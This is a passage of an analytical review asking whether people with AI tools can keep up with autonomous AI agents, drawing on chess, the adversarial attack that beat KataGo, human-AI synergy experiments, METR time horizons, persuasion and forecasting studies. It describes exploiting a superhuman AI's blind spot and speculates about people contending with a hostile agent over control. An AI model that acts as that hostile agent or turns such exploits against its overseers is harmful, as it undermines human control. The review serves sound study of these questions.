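Yudkowsky uses this game as evidence that a crowd can't combine its members' strategic ability. The result shows that one exceptional player could beat thousands of weaker players who had chess programs, but the game was close and he had to work very hard. The programs were also much weaker than today's. If every voter had followed a modern engine, Kasparov would almost certainly not have won.

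A smaller group did better in 2007. Morrow and about 20 others played the former correspondence champion Gert Jan Timmerman, and both sides used engines extensively. The team members divided up the possible continuations, analysed them separately and reported back. They never found a forced win, but they kept choosing the moves that would be hardest for one person to answer, until Timmerman missed the line that would have saved him.

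The engines may have been decisive because they let people divide up the strategic analysis. Each member could check one branch and return a score that the others could use. This division of work is more like Boeing's engineers designing an airliner than a company choosing its best Go player. Two games can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that how a group organises its analysis matters at least as much as its size.

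### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. One of the strongest is KataGo, which anyone can download. In 2022, researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained another program solely to beat it. Their program played a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and received a reward for winning. It learned to beat KataGo almost every time, although it played so oddly that a human amateur could beat it.

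In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the method and used it in 2023 to beat KataGo without computer help during the games.

The Go program KataGo shows that a program can be superhuman on average and still fail badly in a situation that rarely comes up in its training. A commenter in Munn (2025), *Hi... I'm working on engine research*, a forum discussion about chess engines, concluded that KataGo hadn't understood the concept of a group of stones. That seems too strong, since KataGo handles most groups better than any human.

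KataGo's developers responded by adding positions like these to its training. In 2024, members of the same research group tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat all three systems most of the time.

This is encouraging for people facing a more capable agent, because they don't have to be better than it at everything if they can use tools to find and exploit a weakness.

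However, the researchers could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. People in a conflict might not have a copy of the hostile agent, and the agent might notice the trick and change its behaviour after losing once. The agent could also use the same method against the AI systems people rely on for defence.

### Conditions that games leave out

Games have fixed rules. A chess player can't win by recruiting the opponent's engine operator, hiding a second army or cutting off the electricity. These limits could disadvantage either agents or humans using non-agentic machines. Outside games, an agent might be especially good at inventing strategies that its opponents hadn't thought to prohibit, but people can use their control of buildings and power supplies.

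Chess also gives both players equal resources, apart from White's first move, and it allows draws. Companies and armies rarely start equal, and a struggle over control of the future might not allow a stable draw. Go usually doesn't have draws, because the player who moves second receives compensation that includes half a point. The starting conditions would then determine which of two perfect players won.

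Both players can also see the whole board, so an engine can check a person's idea using all the relevant facts, as it did with Edwards's bishop sacrifice. A manager may know something about a customer that no machine has on record, and could then add much more than a chess player does. But an agent with access to millions of private messages could have information that the manager lacks.

Finally, the correspondence results depend on five days of thinking time per move. With one second per move, a person relaying an engine's moves would lose on time to the same engine playing alone.

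## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

No one seems to have properly measured what a person adds to a chess engine, but researchers have measured what people add to AI in many other tasks, from diagnosing illnesses to identifying birds in photographs.

### Augmentation and synergy

The most useful experiments have three arms, or conditions: people work alone, the AI works alone, and people work with the AI. If H, A and C are the average scores of the humans, the AI and the combination, then

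augmentation means C > H, and

synergy means C > max(H, A).

So augmentation requires the combination to beat the people alone, and synergy requires it to beat the AI alone as well.

Ángel Cabrera and two co-authors asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The predictions helped people, but letting the AI decide by itself would have been more accurate.

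But the same figures partly support Grace. The AI was 18 points ahead of people working without it, but only 4 points ahead of people who had it as a tool. Comparing the AI only with unaided people would have made its advantage look more than four times as large.

Many experiments have no AI-only arm. They can detect augmentation, but they can't show whether the people were contributing anything.

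### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, including the hotel experiment, in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. A search for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three arms found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 370 effect sizes, each comparing a combination with people alone and with the AI alone.

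The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between individuals. If it is 10 points and the combination scores 2.3 points below the baseline, g is −0.23.

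That was also the average result when the baseline was the better of the two partners (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the baseline was people alone, g was +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score at about the 74th percentile of people without it.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g against people alone | g against the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
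| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

The two figures in the bottom row measure the same thing, because the human is the better partner there. They differ only because they come from separate statistical models.

In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Combinations did significantly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks, although the gain of 0.19 in creation tasks is too uncertain to rule out zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports the researchers' explanation that creation tasks such as designing an image take both inspiration, where people excel, and detailed execution, which AI often does well.

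The results depended more on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. Cabrera's team used the same set-up for identifying birds, where people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

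Grace's claim depends on a slightly different comparison, between the combination and the AI alone. Across all the experiments, the combination was ahead by 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Where the AI was the stronger partner, the combination was behind by 0.53. The second figure is more relevant because an advanced agent would usually be the stronger partner. A disadvantage of that size is real, but it would decide a conflict only if the two sides were otherwise close.

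Results also vary widely around the averages. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 combinations outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. The method is also slightly unfair to combinations, because it picks the better of the human and the AI after the scores are known. An employer would have to choose in advance and would sometimes choose wrong.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The search ended only months after ChatGPT appeared, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes come from experiments in which researchers simulated the AI's advice rather than using a working system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the systems were classifiers, which sort things into categories, and warns against assuming that the figures apply to current models.

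### Newer experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI. They covered 420 papers, almost all of them new. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

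So the pattern held through a large change in technology. But there is much less evidence on synergy than one might expect from 420 papers, because only 54 of 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Those 54 may also be unusual, because researchers are more likely to include an AI-only arm when the AI can do the whole task, and a person has least to add on those tasks.

AI agents did most of the work for this analysis. They searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, following a protocol the researchers wrote. A model from a different company re-examined samples of the agents' work. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there could be unnoticed errors. The project is an example of people working with directed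 agents, but nobody has measured whether the people and agents together did better than the agents would have alone.

### Physicians with language models

Medicine has some of the best recent experiments. They usually give physicians written cases and score their diagnoses or treatment plans.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and co-authors, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had a median of 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

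*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with a more structured method. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either combination.

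Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. Each physician answered alone, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA and could change their answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time.

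| Experiment | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | AI's lead over physicians alone | AI's lead over physicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and co-authors | 74% | 76% | About 90% | 16 points | About 14 points |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% | 15 points | 5–8 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 16.7 points | 4.9 points |

The AI outperformed unaided physicians by a similar margin in all three experiments, but giving physicians access to it closed about an eighth of the gap in one and more than two-thirds in another. The cases, scoring and models all differed, so we can't be sure why. One plausible reason is that physicians in the 2024 trial had to decide whether and how to ask for the AI's opinion, while those in the two later experiments could hardly avoid seeing it.

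A larger study suggests that this matters even with a much newer model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, since revised) tested 101 physicians on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. AI improved their treatment plans, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone.

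Some physicians never used the AI available to them, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. They often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included these, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. The scoring may favour machines somewhat, since it penalises plans for omitting anything important, and a busy physician may not write down every step they would take.

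The format of the advice also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw a model's standard answer scored 5 points higher than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Pooling the medical trials doesn't yet help much. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten qualifying peer-reviewed studies as of June 2025. Two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and the confidence interval for their pooled effect ran from one-twelfth of the unaided rate to 33 times that rate. In studies with three arms, people working with the AI didn't always beat the AI alone.

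### Experienced programmers

The best-known trial outside medicine is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers to work on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

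The slowdown is less certain than the programmers' error about it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with another method suited to small samples and got a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower. It also calculated that AI could have helped on between 2.6% and 82.1% of the tasks. This second range is so wide because the programmers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

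METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, AI cut task time by 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose nine tasks take 5 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes 20 hours without it and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, or by 28%, but if the programmer withholds the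 tenth task, the trial will measure no effect.

Neither trial had an AI-only arm, so they measured the effect of giving people AI and did not directly test whether the AI would have done better alone. In the second trial, many of the programmers were directing agents, so it is weak evidence about people with non-agentic tools.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Tests on written cases and software leave out manual work. Hong and co-authors (February 2026) studied 153 novices in a biology laboratory, some of whom could use mid-2025 language models. The core sequence of procedures was completed by 5.2% of participants with access to a model and 6.6% of those without.

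If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Still, it suggests that a model's written knowledge doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. A language model without a robot couldn't have completed the procedures either, so the person was necessary here and probably also the bottleneck.

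### How people lower a combination's performance

People can rely on an AI too much or too little, and the two mistakes affect the comparison with an agent differently. The counts in Chanda and colleagues' paper allow a breakdown of all 736 decisions in their experiment.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
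| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | All | 736 | 608 |

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Physicians did this in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Sources made over-reliance more likely. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. But sources also helped them accept good advice, which they took 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% if none did.

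Over-reliance can also make people overconfident. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial that 76 physicians completed. The physicians with AI made more accurate diagnoses than those with only the internet, but they were more often highly confident when they were wrong.

Following bad advice can make people do worse than they would alone. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors, consultants with AI worked faster and completed more work on tasks the AI could do well. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it.

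The combination can be less accurate than the AI alone only if people reject some of the AI's right answers. Over-reliance on a single answer can't cause this, because the AI alone would have given the same wrong answer. The physicians rejected CORA's advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it could have corrected them, and in 6 other cases they abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with. They did worse than CORA because they lost these 67 right answers and corrected only 31 of its wrong ones.

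In terms of the reviewer-error formula, the physicians corrected 34% of CORA's errors and spoiled 10% of its right answers. At those rates, human review would improve only a system that was wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. This is one experiment with one type of question, and another group of physicians might have had quite different rates. Still, it supports Gwern's expectation that review eventually does more harm than good, at least when people review every answer and have no particular reason to know more than the system.

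Even when people don't reduce accuracy, they take time. In Goh's trial, physicians with the language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each case. If the model alone needed 30 seconds, it would be 17 times as fast, even if the physicians had accepted every answer. People may also spend time later. In METR's first trial, according to *Counting the Bandages*, programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their work after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, although this difference could be due to chance.

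### When people improve on the AI

In the experiment with CORA, the physician and the system often made different mistakes, and both were wrong at first in only 44 of the 736 decisions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone. The physicians therefore knew enough for synergy, but they couldn't reliably tell when to use what they knew.

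If the two had made their errors independently, both would have been wrong in only about 27 cases. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, which limits how much a second opinion can add. Software can sometimes combine the opinions better than a person does. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy is well documented when people and AI judge separately and a statistical method merges their judgements.

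People may also have information that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI that sees only medical records is right in 85 of 100 cases. In 10 of the 100, the patient has told the doctor something decisive that isn't in the records, and the AI gets 5 of those 10 wrong. A doctor who overrules the AI only in those 5 cases raises the score to 90. A more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily remove this advantage, but an AI that listened to the consultation might.

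*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends asking which partner has relevant information that the other lacks, and when to get each partner's judgement before they communicate. In one experiment included in the 2024 meta-analysis, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and told the AI what they thought of particular features. The AI then made the assessment with 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their input.

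Practice might help too, but few experiments have given people much chance to learn. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants typically did 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

Explanations of the AI's answers seemed to help only when people also got feedback. With both, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by an average of 0.30, although the uncertainty includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse. This is plausible, because people who see the correct answers can learn which explanations to distrust. But none of the experiments deliberately varied whether people got feedback, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

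Dividing the work better can spare people from reviewing everything. In an image-classification experiment by Hemmer and co-authors, the AI passed an image to a person when it estimated that the person was more likely to be right. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The *AutoAnalysis* results also link dividing the work to more synergy, though only as a correlation.

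Some ways of dividing work between people and AI are unhelpful. When people edited summaries of posts drafted by an AI, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people alone.

In the successful experiments with therapists and images, the AI either made the final assessment or decided who would make it, while people supplied information or handled selected cases. This is good evidence that people can add something to a stronger AI, but weaker evidence for keeping a person in charge of every step, as Grace's person with tools would be.

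### Longer jobs and better operators

Nearly all of these experiments involve jobs that take minutes or hours. In the AI-only arm, the AI usually answers a question, and nobody tests whether it could pursue an objective for weeks. Long jobs could favour agents, because a person may lose track of what the AI has done. They could also favour people working with AI, who would have time to learn its weaknesses and notice when a project was going wrong.

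The experiments also measure average participants, including many people doing small online tasks for pay. In a serious conflict, each side would presumably choose its best operators and train them. The early freestyle chess tournaments suggest that such people can be far better than average at using a machine. Experts with a year's practice using a model might do much better than physicians who exchange two messages with it, but they might just learn to accept its advice more often.

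Most participants also had to use the interface and procedure the researchers chose. In the CORA experiment, physicians could read CORA's answer and sources and then change their own answer, but they had no second AI to criticise the first.

The experiments don't test a whole organisation either. An organisation can measure how well each arrangement does on each task and choose accordingly. If it had to classify equal numbers of hotel reviews and bird photographs, it would get 73% right using the AI alone, 79.5% using the combination for everything, and 81.5% using the AI alone for the reviews and the combination for the photographs. But it would then be classifying the reviews without people, and as AI improves, it may have a reason to do the same with more of its work.

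## Tests of AI systems working alone against experts

An organisation can leave people out of a task only if the AI can do all of it. Several recent tests gave an AI system a whole task and compared its work with that of experts or with earlier expert results. None was designed to give the experts the model they were competing against, so none is an equal-tools comparison. In the forecasting contests and a study of office work, people could use whatever AI they chose. In a persuasion experiment, some people could practise with the AI but couldn't use it during the contest. In the other tests, either there were no human contestants or it is unclear whether the experts had AI.

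Most of these tests therefore probably exaggerate an agent's lead over people with tools. A comparison with unaided physicians would have had the same effect in the medical trials.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time. METR would expect an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

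METR pays professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can. It usually measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in the time experts take, not the time an agent spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

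METR uses the professionals' times to measure how long tasks are, not to compare the professionals with the agent. The professionals generally get the same instructions and resources as the agents, but METR doesn't specify whether those include an AI model. They are also new to the project, and somebody who already knew it would usually be faster. On the other hand, METR leaves out their failed attempts when it averages their times, so if an agent completes half of the 12-hour tasks, we can't infer that an expert would have completed all of them.

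OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. These estimates don't all come from the same set of tasks. METR re-estimated 14 models when it moved to a larger set, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

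#### 50%, 80% and 99% reliability

Success half the time isn't good enough for many jobs, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. How much shorter this is depends on b. Suppose b is 1, so that the odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours then has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. These illustrative figures suggest why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

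Which horizon matters depends on the consequences of failure. An agent looking for a proof can try again if it fails, but one moving money out of a company's account may get only one attempt.

Trying again also helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its overall success rate would be 50% on the first attempt and at most 67% however many times it tried. People using GPT-5 as a tool would help mainly on the tasks it always failed, provided they could recognise them.

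#### Readings above 16 hours

In May 2026, when METR published a reading for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks in its original set took experts between one second and 16 hours, and even the larger set has few very long ones. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to estimate the task length at which the agent's success rate would fall to 50%, using tasks that are nearly all shorter. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the lengths of the long tasks are more often guesses, because paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive.

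The margin of error was already very wide below that limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's reading of 12 hours is good evidence that it was better than its predecessors, but not of how much better.

Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

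METR released a new version of its chart in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

#### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test on it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon also varies between fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR expects horizons across all valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

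Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. METR's measurements could still be right about its own tasks even if those extrapolations are wrong about office work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also run agents on simulated computer networks. Newer agents have generally got further by themselves than older ones. These results don't establish how an agent would do against defenders who had an equally good model as a tool.

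### Persuading people in conversation

Agents need people's cooperation for many things, so persuasion is an important test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

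The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change in people's ratings, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
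|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead in the bottom row comes from a slightly different calculation, which put its lead over the same group before coaching at 6.0 points. During the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results could be due to chance. No persuader's individual estimate was higher than the AI's average.

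The humans couldn't use AI during these conversations, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. So the experiment compares AI with unaided experts, some of whom had trained with AI.

Another part of the experiment suggests how much difference a tool would make. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

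The AI apparently won by supplying more information, without any special insight into people's minds. A canvasser who could send the AI's drafts could offer the same information. Reading each draft would take perhaps a minute, and the effect of that delay is unknown because the experiment limited speed and length together. I expect the canvasser would close most of the gap in a single conversation.

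An AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once, though, and a person who reads every draft can't.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

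Much of this advantage had faded when the researchers contacted the audience again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. All the conversations were in text between strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do much better than a canvasser. An AI that talked to the same people every week might do better too, but nobody has tested that yet.

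### Open problems in mathematics

Some tests in mathematics have no human contestants. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems as the most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a good journal if a person had found it.

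An agent gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

In effect, the benchmark compares the agent with all the mathematicians who had tried these problems before, with whatever tools they had. Solving even one problem is therefore impressive, because no one had managed it. But a score of 3% is hard to interpret, because the benchmark doesn't also compare the agent with a mathematician who has $300 worth of time and the same AI as a tool. Such a mathematician might well solve none of the problems, or might notice which ones were worth spending the whole budget on.

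The budget and the choice of system matter. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes any solution by a person or an AI, under any conditions, so it doesn't measure what agents can do alone. But it shows that somebody with the right resources could solve many of the problems less than three months after Bloom chose them.

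### Research with and without a clear score

Two studies of AI research reached nearly opposite results, probably because they tested different kinds of research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten known faults in language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed new training methods and data. Public benchmarks already measured these faults, so the agents had a clear score to improve.

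Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI methods outperformed theirs. These AI methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI because it sets the agents' best methods against people's one-shot methods, which more rounds of testing might have improved. But the study also started some agents with the human researchers' ideas, and this didn't improve the agents' results. Of all these tests, this comes closest to measuring what a person adds to an agent, although the people supplied only the starting ideas and couldn't redirect the agents later.

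In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no ready-made score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

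The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample. The original authors had also spent months on their own answers and may have judged a different approach too harshly. But they knew the questions better than anybody else, so their verdict is probably more reliable than that of an overworked reviewer new to the problem.

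METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A person using the same model might have done well in both studies. In the second, the agents could already do the engineering but lacked good judgement about what to investigate, which a person might have supplied. Grace's argument needs that division of work. But a person who left the agents to do days of engineering would be directing agents rather than using a non-agentic machine.

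### Forecasting

Forecasting contests come closest to Grace's comparison, because the people in them can use AI. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on 99 questions in early 2026. The questions covered topics such as elections and Tesla's deliveries. Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side and hid the professionals' answers from the bots.

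The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, with a confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where zero would mean equal accuracy. The average was about −20 in the previous comparison, in 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots had a larger margin on many of the questions where they did better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot.

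*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, notes that professional forecasters use language models too. So people with some AI tools were slightly ahead of AI alone, or level with it. This only weakly supports Grace's view, because nobody controlled which models the professionals used or recorded how much they relied on them. The professionals might have done just as well without AI, or much worse.

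The bots had improved by September. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in that season's Metaculus Cup, and people came third and fourth. The creator of the winning bot had spent less than 150 hours on it.

It's hard to say how good the human entrants were. Anyone can enter, and the cup rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth for longest, which suits a program that updates reliably. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares results like these to exhibition matches. The cup also can't show whether people with AI do better than AI alone, because human entrants may use AI as much or as little as they want. An experiment with 991 people found that an AI assistant made their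 forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate, but that is evidence of augmentation, not synergy.

The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in accuracy. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, which is about a thousand times as fast. If a person spent an hour checking the AI's forecast, the whole process would take 70 minutes. That is fast enough for most large decisions, but too slow for a system that needs thousands of forecasts a day.

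Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, but someone choosing a strategy needs to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Karnofsky writes this as f(a, D) in his sketch of a tool. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts thought the systems had probably improved since, but were still behind the best human forecasters. If so, success in the cup overstates how well an agent could plan.

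### Office work and the 68.7% figure

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared agents with freelancers on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and logo design. Three qualified freelancers did each task with any software they liked, including AI. Four agent systems did the same tasks alone.

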